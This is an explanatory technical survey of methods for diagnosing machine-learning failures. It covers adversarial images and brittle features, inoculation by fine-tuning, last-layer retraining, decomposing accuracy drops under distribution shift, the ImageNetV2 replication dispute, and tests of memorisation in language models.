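1. A generative model changes an image as little as it can until the classifier gives a different answer.
2. A reviewer compares the two images and decides whether the feature that really defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, the new image keeps the old label. It is a counterexample to whatever rule the classifier uses.
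4. The developer adds the new images to the training data and retrains the classifier.

The first two steps are enough for a diagnosis. The generated follicle images changed the follicle's size before retraining and the surrounding cells afterwards. For a classifier of smiling faces, the generated images changed a copyright tag before retraining and the expression afterwards. The reviewer has to know what a growing follicle looks like, but doesn't need to suspect in advance that size is the shortcut.

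Retraining on the counterexamples raised accuracy on the follicles from 65.9% to 83.9%, with big and small follicles of both kinds weighted equally. In most of the experiments, though, the reviewer was another classifier, trained on data from which the researchers had removed any artificial cue. A developer would rarely have such a classifier. Human reviewers also improved the results in a simple test with artificial squares. The method also depends heavily on the generator. The squares classifier reached 94.5% with the generator that Bender and colleagues recommend, but stayed at 51.1% with a different one. If no generated image reveals a cue, there may still be one that the generator failed to find.

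### Adversarial images and brittle features

A generator that looks for the smallest image change that alters the model's answer may find one that nobody can see. The result is an adversarial image, like the digits that set off the alarm in the MNIST experiment, and the reviewer would see no change to judge.

For years, many researchers regarded adversarial images as a kind of malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they exploit patterns that really do predict the answer. Suppose there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a feature is a number $f(x)$ that the network computes from the image. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that

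$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change $\delta$ that is still too small to matter to a person:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A brittle feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, if $y\,f(x)$ averages 0.3 and an invisible change to the image can always lower it by 0.5, the feature helps on ordinary images, but the average falls to −0.2 under attack.

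To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images with seemingly wrong labels:

1. They took a CIFAR-10 training photograph, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as "frog".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier answered "frog". To a person, the photograph still showed a dog.
3. They labelled it "frog", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
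4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

When the researchers chose each wrong class at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives about 95%. In a stricter version, all photographs of a given class received the same wrong label, so that every dog was labelled "frog". A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to 0%. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so the faint patterns that turned dogs into "frogs" must also occur in photographs of real frogs.

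A brittle feature works on ordinary data, so training on more data of the same kind would not make a network rely on it less, and a high score on an ordinary test does not show that it is absent. Different networks can learn the same brittle features, which helps explain why an image designed to fool one network often fools others.

Critics accept the experiment but dispute how broadly its conclusions apply. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images, so at least some adversarial images exploit quirks of a single network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the result is one case of a more general effect, in which even a network's wrong answers contain information about what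 it has learned, and a second network can recover that information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the brittle features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as without labels, so they may be useful mainly for one style of training.

The critics' objections do not refute the main point that some brittle features predict the answer on ordinary images, but it is still hard to prove that one of these features caused a particular failure. An attacker can change almost any of an ordinary classifier's answers with an invisible edit, so finding an edit that corrects one error is very weak evidence of what caused it. Testing a classifier with robust training and similar accuracy would be more informative. If it correctly classifies the failed images much more often than other images the first classifier got wrong, brittle features are a plausible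 cause.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A developer can also test a suspicion by changing the model. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) takes a model that does well on its original test and badly on a challenge set, trains it further on a small number of challenge examples, and measures it on both tests again. The paper calls this inoculation because the model receives a small dose of what harms it. The table uses invented scores to illustrate the three outcomes for a model that scored 80% on the original test and 50% on the challenge set before inoculation.

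| Outcome | Original test afterwards | Challenge set afterwards | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 80% | 79% | The original training data lacked examples of this kind. |
| The gap stays | 80% | 51% | This type of model has trouble with the task itself. |
| The original score falls | 68% | 78% | The two datasets conflict, or the challenge set has a cue of its own. |

Liu and colleagues observed all three outcomes. One of their challenge sets added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs, which changes the wording but not the answer. Another added "and false is not true", which misleads a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction. On both sets, training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the performance gap for one of the two models, with no loss on the original test. Those examples amount to less than 0.03% of the original training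 data, so the failures probably came from something missing in that data that was easy to add.

Training on misspelled sentences did little to narrow the performance gap, even for a version of the model that read words letter by letter. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the model. But the gap can also persist because the model received too little of this training, or because the challenge items are faulty.

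The third outcome occurred with questions about numbers, such as whether 350 pounds of cement is less than 750 pounds. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples but became much worse on the original test. It is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the answer "neutral". Three simple rules like this were enough to score over 80%.

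The model may therefore have exchanged one shortcut for another, and this can happen even when the gap closes. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a new set of questions about numbers. BERT learned to answer them after about 10,000 examples, which by Liu and colleagues' reasoning would point mainly to a gap in the original data. But when Rozen and colleagues trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges, it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. It seems to have memorised the order of the numbers in the training range. The diagnosis also depends heavily on the number of training examples, because after a few hundred BERT would have seemed unable to learn the task.

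When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, BERT did very well on HANS. But when they left out the pairs in which the second sentence follows from a passive first sentence, and kept the pairs in which it does not, BERT scored 0% on the kind they had left out. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

The control is a second challenge set that poses the same problem without the new cue. Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the end of a passage, so a model can pass by ignoring the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (Chen and Tanrikulu, 2024) removes this cue by shuffling the sentences of each passage. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

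| | Original questions | Misleading sentence at the end | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inoculation | 78.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| After 700 random examples | 76.4 | 74.6 | 67.0 |
| After 500 selected examples | 75.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 |

Before inoculation, shuffling the sentences lowered the model's score by only 2 points, so it does not make the questions much harder. After inoculation with random examples, shuffling lowered the score by 7.6 points. These examples raised the score by 11 points with the misleading sentence at the end but by only 5.4 points with the sentences shuffled, so about half of the improvement seems to depend on position. Chen and Tanrikulu suggest that selecting the examples on which the model's predictions varied most during training reduces this problem. Their method produced the highest scores on both challenge sets, but shuffling then lowered the score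 by 8.7 points, so the model seems to have relied on position at least as much as it did with random examples.

### Retraining only the last layer

Inoculation changes the whole network, so a developer can't tell whether it taught the model something new or only made it use something it had already learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separate these possibilities by changing only the last step. Just before its answer, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers $z$. The last layer gives each class $c$ a score,

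$$s_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

and the class with the highest score is the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues keep everything that produces $z$ fixed and learn new weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ from a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicts the label. For the bird classifier, this set contains equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water.

If accuracy recovers, $z$ must already have contained the core feature, and the old weights had relied too much on the cue. In the bird test, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to 93%. In a test of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where nearly all the blond people were women, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47% to 88%. The remedy in such cases requires neither a larger model nor a new training run.

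The new weights can't create a feature that $z$ lacks, so this test is less likely than inoculation to teach the model a new shortcut. It could still move the model from one existing shortcut to another. For example, if the balanced photographs of waterbirds all came from one photographer, the last layer might use the photographer's style. The developer also has to know which cue to balance.

A failure to recover is harder to interpret. Bender and colleagues tried last-layer retraining on their five datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged equally over images with and without the cue in each class.

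| | Original network | Last layer retrained | Retrained on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces with a copyright tag | 51.3 | 53.0 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue from different hospitals | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 73.3 | 83.9 |

On the tumour images, new last-layer weights alone achieved about 70% of the improvement that the counterexamples did, so the network had already learned a good deal about tumours. On the squares and the smiling faces, they achieved almost nothing. Those networks may never have learned the core feature, because the cue was so reliable that they didn't need it. But there may also have been too few exceptions to find good weights, since a correlation of 0.96 between cue and label would leave only about 20 among the 1,000 images. Last-layer retraining worked better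 with more images, but so did the original networks, so the larger samples don't settle which explanation is right. A developer could find out by retraining the small network's last layer on a large balanced set, which is easy to produce for artificial squares, while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

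## Splitting an accuracy drop after the data change

After deployment, the data often change in ways the developer did not choose. Accuracy can fall when a hospital adopts a model trained at another hospital, for example, or when a model has to read newer satellite images. A developer with labelled cases from both the old and the new data can calculate how much of the drop comes from each kind of change.

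### Three parts of a fall

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the fall into three parts. They measure performance by loss, which is higher when a model's answer is worse. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the average loss is the error rate. For an input $x$, $R_P(x)$ is the model's average loss in the training data P, and $R_Q(x)$ is its average loss in the new data Q. The two can differ because people with identical census records may mostly have jobs in one state but not in another.

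A comparison of $R_P$ and $R_Q$ makes sense only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both and none to inputs that one dataset lacks. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of input $x$ in P and Q, then

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The rise in average loss from P to Q is the sum of three steps:

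$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

The first term is large if the new data contain more of the inputs that the model already found hard in training. The second is large if the same inputs now tend to have different answers. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that it rarely or never met in training. (The density check described earlier looks for single inputs of this kind, while this term measures what they cost on average.)

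Suppose a model reads scans at a hospital where half the patients are young adults (a) and half are elderly (b). It then moves to a hospital where half are elderly (b) and half are children (c).

| | Share of P | Share of Q | Share of S | Loss under P | Loss under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: young adults | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | |
| b: elderly patients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| c: children | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | | 0.50 |

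The average loss is 0.20 at the first hospital and 0.425 at the second, a rise of 0.225. Only elderly patients occur at both, so S consists of them. Their loss at the first hospital is 0.30, which is 0.10 above the average there, so the first term is 0.10. Their loss rises to 0.35 at the second hospital, so the second term is 0.05. The children raise the second hospital's average 0.075 above the elderly patients' loss there, so the third term is 0.075.

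This split is reasonable, but others are possible. Elderly patients make up half of both groups, so the increase could also be split into 0.20 from replacing young adults with children and 0.025 from the change among elderly patients. The middle term measures the change among shared inputs as if they were the whole dataset. If the developer restored the old loss of 0.30 for elderly patients, the average loss at the second hospital would fall by only 0.025, half of the middle term. This difference matters more when the two datasets overlap less.

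### How a classifier supplies the weights

S is a theoretical construct, so nobody can collect data from it directly. Cai and colleagues approximate it by reweighting the data they have:

1. Pool the old and new inputs, and train a second classifier to tell which dataset each one came from, using the input but not the answer.
2. Weight each old case by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old.
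3. Calculate the weighted average loss in each dataset. These two averages estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$, and the ordinary averages supply the other two numbers.

This works because, with equal numbers of old and new cases, the true probability that input $x$ is new is $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Multiplying $p(x)$ by this probability gives the density of S, up to a constant factor. For example, if an input is three times as common in the old data as in the new, the probability that it is new is 0.25. Old cases get a weight of 0.25 and new ones 0.75, so after weighting, the input is equally common in both. In the hospital example, young adults and children get a weight of 0 because the classifier can always identify them as old or new.

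When the datasets differ in size, the weights need a correction. If $\pi$ is the classifier's probability that a case is new and $\alpha$ is the share of new cases in the pool, then

$$w_P = \frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}, \qquad w_Q = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With 900 old and 100 new cases, an input equally common in both datasets has $\pi = 0.1$. The weights are then 0.56 for an old case and 5 for a new one, which compensates for having nine times as many old cases.

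Mehrbakhsh and colleagues compared an easy and a hard test by reweighting instances by difficulty, which needs only one number per instance. Here the weights depend on the whole input, which can leave no shared inputs to compare. This happens, for example, if every new photograph comes from a camera with a different resolution, because a good classifier can then tell all the new photographs from the old ones. The method also needs enough labelled new cases to measure the loss, though far fewer than it takes to train a new model.

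### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts from census records whether a person has a job, and on models that identify land use from satellite images. The table gives each term in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
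| Employment, trained only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. About three quarters of the drop came from a change in how the census records related to employment. Cai and colleagues had caused this change on purpose by withholding each person's level of education. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so a person with the same recorded age and background is more likely to have a job there. A new model trained only on West Virginia data, but with education included, was 70% accurate in Maryland.

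The decomposition indicated the right kind of cause, but it did not show that the missing variable was education. A developer who didn't know how Cai and colleagues had set up the experiment would have to guess which variable was missing. A missing variable can also produce a large middle term even when employers in the two states behave the same way.

The two age experiments tested whether the method could distinguish a severe shift from a mild one. A model trained only on people up to 25 had an accuracy of 66% on the general population, and almost all of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs. Training on people of all ages raised its accuracy to 73%. In the milder case, the training data included older people but too few of them. Giving those people more weight in training raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, with no new data. Yet the term for unfamiliar inputs was again the largest, and a developer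 who took it literally would have collected more data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third terms can be arbitrary. It makes sense to check whether the old data contain any cases of the kind that fails before paying for new data.

The satellite images in the training set dated from before 2013, while those in the new set dated from 2016 or later and covered a different mix of regions. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with a domain-adversarial neural network, which learns internal numbers that can't be used to tell whether an image is old or new. This is supposed to make the new images more familiar to the network. They applied the decomposition to each network's internal numbers instead of the pixels.

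Adversarial training reduced the two terms that depend on the mix of inputs from 7.4 points in total to 1.7. But the middle term rose from about 0 to 5.3, and the adversarially trained network was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary one. This can happen when the two sets of images differ in what they show. If the new set contains more airports, for instance, a network that has to make both sets look alike may give some airports the same internal numbers as farmland.

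The same change in images therefore appeared as unfamiliarity in one network and as a changed relation in the other. The terms describe the data as represented by whatever the developer chose to condition on, not the images alone.

### When "harder" hides a shortcut

In this method, a harder input is one on which this model has a higher loss. This differs from difficulty defined for a reference population, and a shortcut can raise this model's loss on inputs that most other systems would handle easily.

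Suppose a bird classifier relies on the background. In its training data, 90% of birds appear against their usual background, and it misclassifies 5% of them. The other 10% are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and it misclassifies 60% of those. The new data contain only birds against the unusual background, so the error rate rises from 10.5% to 60%. The right answer for each photograph has not changed, and the classifier saw such photographs in training, so the whole rise of 49.5 points counts as "harder familiar inputs". A developer could easily conclude that the new photographs are hard.

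Cai and colleagues let the developer replace the input $x$ in all three terms with any other description of the case, $Z$, such as one variable, a label, or a note about how the data were collected. The developer can then test a suspected cue. The next table shows how the same rise divides if half the photographs in each dataset show water.

| Conditioned on | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
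|---|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The background only | 0 | 49.5 | 0 |
| The background and the type of bird | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |

When the developer conditions on the background alone, the rise moves to the middle term, because the mix of backgrounds is the same in both datasets. Photographs with water have an error rate of 10.5% in the old data and 60% in the new. The last row is needed to rule out blurry new photographs as the cause. Among landbirds on water, the error rate is 60% in both datasets, whereas blur would have raised it in the new data and left some of the rise in the middle term. So the rise comes entirely from the way birds and backgrounds are paired.

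Landbirds may still be harder to see against water. To check, the developer can run a classifier trained on balanced backgrounds, or ask people to name the birds. The developer can also condition on a difficulty rating that does not come from this model. The first term would then measure an increase in difficulty in the ordinary sense, as long as the rating is sound for the new data.

Like editing inputs, this method requires the developer to suspect a cue first. It also needs a record of that cue for every case.

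### Finding the variables and the subgroups

In tabular data, a developer can let the method search for the variables responsible. The simplest search looks for variables whose averages have changed, but it is not much use, because a change matters only if it affects the model's errors. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The model was 70% accurate on patients in general and 53% accurate on patients with heart failure, and nearly every variable differed significantly between the two groups.

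Feng and colleagues measure this by imagining that only some of the variables had shifted. Let $\Delta$ be the real change in loss for a group of similar cases, and $\Delta_s$ the change that would follow if only the set of variables $s$ had shifted. The value of the set is the share of the variation in $\Delta$ that it explains:

$$v(s) = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]}$$

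The method divides the credit between variables using Shapley values, which average how much a variable adds to every possible set of the others. If income alone explains 60% of the variation, age alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 70%, then income adds 60 points on its own and 50 when age is already included. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 55, and the same calculation gives 15 for age.

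For the heart failure patients, the drop came mainly from a different mix of patients. Conditions caused by drugs or toxins, and mental health or substance use disorders in remission, accounted for most of the part of the drop that the method could attribute to individual variables. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The accuracy of another model, which predicts who has public health insurance, fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. This drop came mainly from a change in how the model's inputs relate to insurance status. The most important variable was income, perhaps because living costs differ between the two states.

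An average can also hide a large drop in a small group. The method in Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, has two stages:

1. Test whether the model has become worse, by more than a chosen tolerance, in any subgroup above a chosen size. One part of the data suggests a candidate subgroup, and the rest tests it.
2. If so, test for each variable or set of variables whether a shift in it alone could account for the change in every such subgroup. The method lists every set that the test fails to rule out.

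Its best result came from another model for predicting hospital readmission, which lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. In a subgroup that included 42% of the new patients, it lost 15.4 points. The number of visits to the emergency department was the leading variable for both the mix of patients and the changed relation. Singh and colleagues suspected that this variable meant something different at the two hospitals, and they found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the new mix of patients no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. Part of the problem was therefore inconsistent data rather than especially hard or strange patients.

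They also retrained the insurance model on everyone with all the variables, which raised its score from 0.692 to 0.730 (guessing scores 0.5). Updating it only for the affected subgroup, with only the demographic variables that the method had listed, raised the score to 0.748. The difference between the two updates is within the margin of error, but the narrower one is less likely to cause harm elsewhere. Full retraining lowered the score in one subgroup to about 0.42.

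Singh and colleagues traced the accuracy drop in the insurance example to demographic variables, while Feng and colleagues traced it to income. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier analysis, by Feng and colleagues, took age, sex and race as given and looked for explanations only among the other variables. Any of these methods can attribute a drop only to the variables it considers.

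The second stage of the 2025 method lists a variable when the test fails to reject it. The test rejects very little when it has little data, so a small dataset makes more variables look like good explanations. The first stage, by contrast, can miss real changes. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each source, it detected a planted change in the relation in only 56% of runs, so detecting no change does not mean that every subgroup is safe.

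Both methods also raise the question of what the loss would have been on the new inputs if the old relation still held. Answering it in the scan example would require knowing how the model would have done on children at a hospital that had none. Cai and colleagues avoid the question by using the shared distribution. Their successors have to assume that every kind of new case also appears at least occasionally in the old data.

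### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best-known dispute about a drop in accuracy concerns ImageNet. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same test photographs for years, and many suspected that the high scores reflected this tuning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then showed paid online workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select every one that contained a given object, such as a goldfish.

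A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Recht and colleagues used this measure to make the new test as clear as the old one. They had at least ten workers judge each photograph, estimated how selection frequencies were distributed in each class of the original test, and picked ten new photographs per class to match that distribution.

Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain this, because with 10,000 photographs it would move a score by about one point at most. Overfitting to the old test did not fit the pattern either. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. (Tuning could still have inflated every score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues admit.)

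They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder for the classifiers. To support this, they made two more versions of the test from the same pool, using photographs that workers had selected more often.

| Version of the new test | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
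| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs, yet accuracy differed by 14 points between the first and the last. Small choices about which photographs to keep evidently affect accuracy a lot.

Recht and colleagues also showed that a rise in difficulty could explain why better classifiers lost less. If the difficulties of a test's photographs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a classifier has skill $s$, a simple model gives its accuracy as

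$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers a classifier of skill 2 from 92% to 86%, and one of skill 1 from 76% to 64%. They offered this only as an illustration.

Two smaller results make other causes less likely. On a similar rebuilt test for CIFAR-10, a classifier trained for robustness lost about as much accuracy as other classifiers that were similarly accurate to begin with, so brittle features probably do not explain that drop. People did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 photographs that were hardest for the classifiers as on the old ones, which suggests that those new photographs were not hard for everyone.

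The accuracy drop did not fit the selection frequencies, which averaged 73% for the matched test and 71% for the original. By that measure, the new photographs should have been no harder.

### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself was biased. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a photograph. The estimate is too high as often as it is too low, but matching on it still produces a bias because the original test photographs had already been filtered for clarity and the new pool had not.

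Suppose every photograph is either clear or unclear, and people select clear ones 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time. A sample of 1,000 photographs from the original test contains 800 clear ones, and a sample of 1,000 from the new pool contains only 200. Ten workers judge each photograph, and the researchers match photographs from the two samples that exactly eight workers selected. Exactly eight workers select a clear photograph 19.4% of the time and an unclear one 12.1% of the time.

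| | Clear, selected by 8 of 10 | Unclear, selected by 8 of 10 | True average selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| New pool | 39 | 97 | 69% |

Both groups have a measured selection frequency of 80%. But most of the photographs from the original test are clear ones that happened to score slightly low, while most of those from the new pool are unclear ones that happened to score high. Replacing the first group with the second therefore makes the test harder, and only judgements from a fresh set of workers can reveal this.

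Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photograph, with old and new photographs mixed in the same grids. On average, the workers selected 85.2% of the original photographs and 80.7% of the new ones, so the new test was now 4.5 points behind, where it had previously been 2 points ahead. Both percentages are higher than before, probably because these workers had to have a good record.

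They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would be if the new test matched the old one. In effect, this is the decomposition by Cai and colleagues with selection frequency as $Z$. Reweighting the new photographs by the fresh measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the bias remained because 40 workers are a finite sample. The jackknife, a standard correction for this bias, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A model that estimated the true selection frequencies directly left a gap of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

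The correction depends on new workers and a statistical model, but the bias also shows up in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the original judgements per photograph, the gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

This supports Recht and colleagues' view that the photographs were harder, but it also means that most of the drop is not evidence that classifiers fail on a faithful copy of their test, because the copy was not faithful. After the correction, it is also no longer clear that better classifiers lost less accuracy, a pattern that had counted against overfitting. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may come from differences between workers that the model does not account for. Some may also arise because the original photographs had passed two sets of judges, years apart, while the new ones had passed only the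 second. Overfitting and a real shift in the photographs are also possible causes.

### Later evidence from people and from extra labels

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the new photographs were harder for people. Five of the researchers trained on the 1,000 classes, then labelled 1,000 photographs from each test without knowing which test each photograph came from. Experts had listed every valid label for each photograph, and any label on the list counted as correct. The table gives percentage accuracy.

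| | Original test | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used classifier | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| The best classifier | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Person E, the best overall on the original test | 97.3 | 96.5 |

All five people scored within one point of their original result, while every classifier lost between 5 and 8 points. Person D and the best classifier started from almost the same accuracy, so the classifier's larger loss can't be an effect of starting lower. Neither D nor E had seen the photographs before. (Later classifiers have overtaken the best of these people, as Vasudevan and colleagues found, but they made that comparison on photographs from the original test.)

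This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that workers selected the new photographs less often. Those workers had to judge 48 small pictures at a time, whereas Shankar and colleagues had a labelling guide and spent a median of 26 seconds on each one. The new photographs seem to have been harder for hurried workers and for the classifiers of the time, but not for trained people who looked carefully. Missing information in the photographs is therefore unlikely to explain the classifiers' drop in accuracy.

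Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the drop to the scoring instead. They counted more than one valid label in about 48% of the ImageNetV2 photographs, compared with about 16% in the original test. If a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a keyboard, a classifier that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong for a valid answer, and this would happen more often on the new test. They ran 315 classifiers on both tests and found that accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. When any valid label counted, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point.

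The extra labels for the two tests came from different projects. Those for ImageNetV2 came from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), and those for the original test came from an earlier effort by another team. If the ImageNetV2 project accepted labels more readily, it would have found more photographs with several labels, and more predictions on the new test would have counted as correct, even if the photographs in the two tests were alike. Shankar and colleagues had the same people label both tests. Anzaku and colleagues themselves report that this team found several valid labels in 30% of the original photographs and 34% of the new ones, a much smaller difference. The classifiers that Shankar and colleagues tested still lost at least 5 points when any valid label counted as correct.

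Multiple labels therefore probably explain less of the drop than the 2024 paper suggests. Anzaku and colleagues themselves found that some of the drop remains. Among photographs with the same number of valid labels, the classifiers were usually worse at finding all those labels on the new test.

Researchers also can't add the two corrections together, because both may remove the same errors. For example, a cluttered photograph of a desk may have several valid labels, and hurried workers may often fail to select it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to have the same people label both tests, then compare photographs that match in both the number of valid labels and a newly measured selection frequency.

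## Language models and agents: complex, unfamiliar or badly tested

A developer needs both the training data and the new data to split an accuracy drop the way Cai and colleagues did. Language models learn from much of the public web and from private collections, and the companies that train them rarely disclose the full list of sources. Outsiders therefore can't be certain that a problem is unfamiliar to a model. This makes it hard to tell whether a model failed because the problem was too complex or because it was too unlike the training data, and whether a model that solved a hard problem had memorised the answer.

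*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible case of memorisation in the AIME mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests the 2025 problems were easier, but language models scored lower. The 2024 problems had been on the web for longer, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. But the competition has few problems each year, so a change of topics could also have favoured people.

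Problems that nobody had solved before are the clearest exception. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) cites reports that AI systems have solved such problems. One example is OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist, although it may have learned many of the methods it needed from its training data.

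### Altered and rare versions of a problem

Researchers can change how familiar a problem is while keeping its complexity about the same, even though they can't measure familiarity. The logic is the same as for the paired edits described earlier. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Anyone who understands the original problem should be able to solve the new one. All the models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. When they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, accuracy fell by as much as 65%.

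The first result is better evidence of memorisation than the second. An irrelevant clause is something extra the model has to ignore, so that version of the problem is harder as well as less familiar. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder if they are larger than the old ones.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewrote 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection in two ways. The original method still worked on the simple rewrites but not on the hard ones, even though those looked similar to the original problems. On the hard rewrites, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Huang and colleagues suspect that models sometimes apply a memorised method without checking whether it fits. Some of the hard rewrites may take more work to solve, however, so it makes sense to read the wrong answers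 too. A model that repeats the steps for the original problem has probably relied on memory.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely one. Both kinds of message require the same steps, and a short program would decode them equally well. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. A follow-up in 2024 found that OpenAI's o1 was much better at rare versions of tasks but still did best when the answer was likely text.

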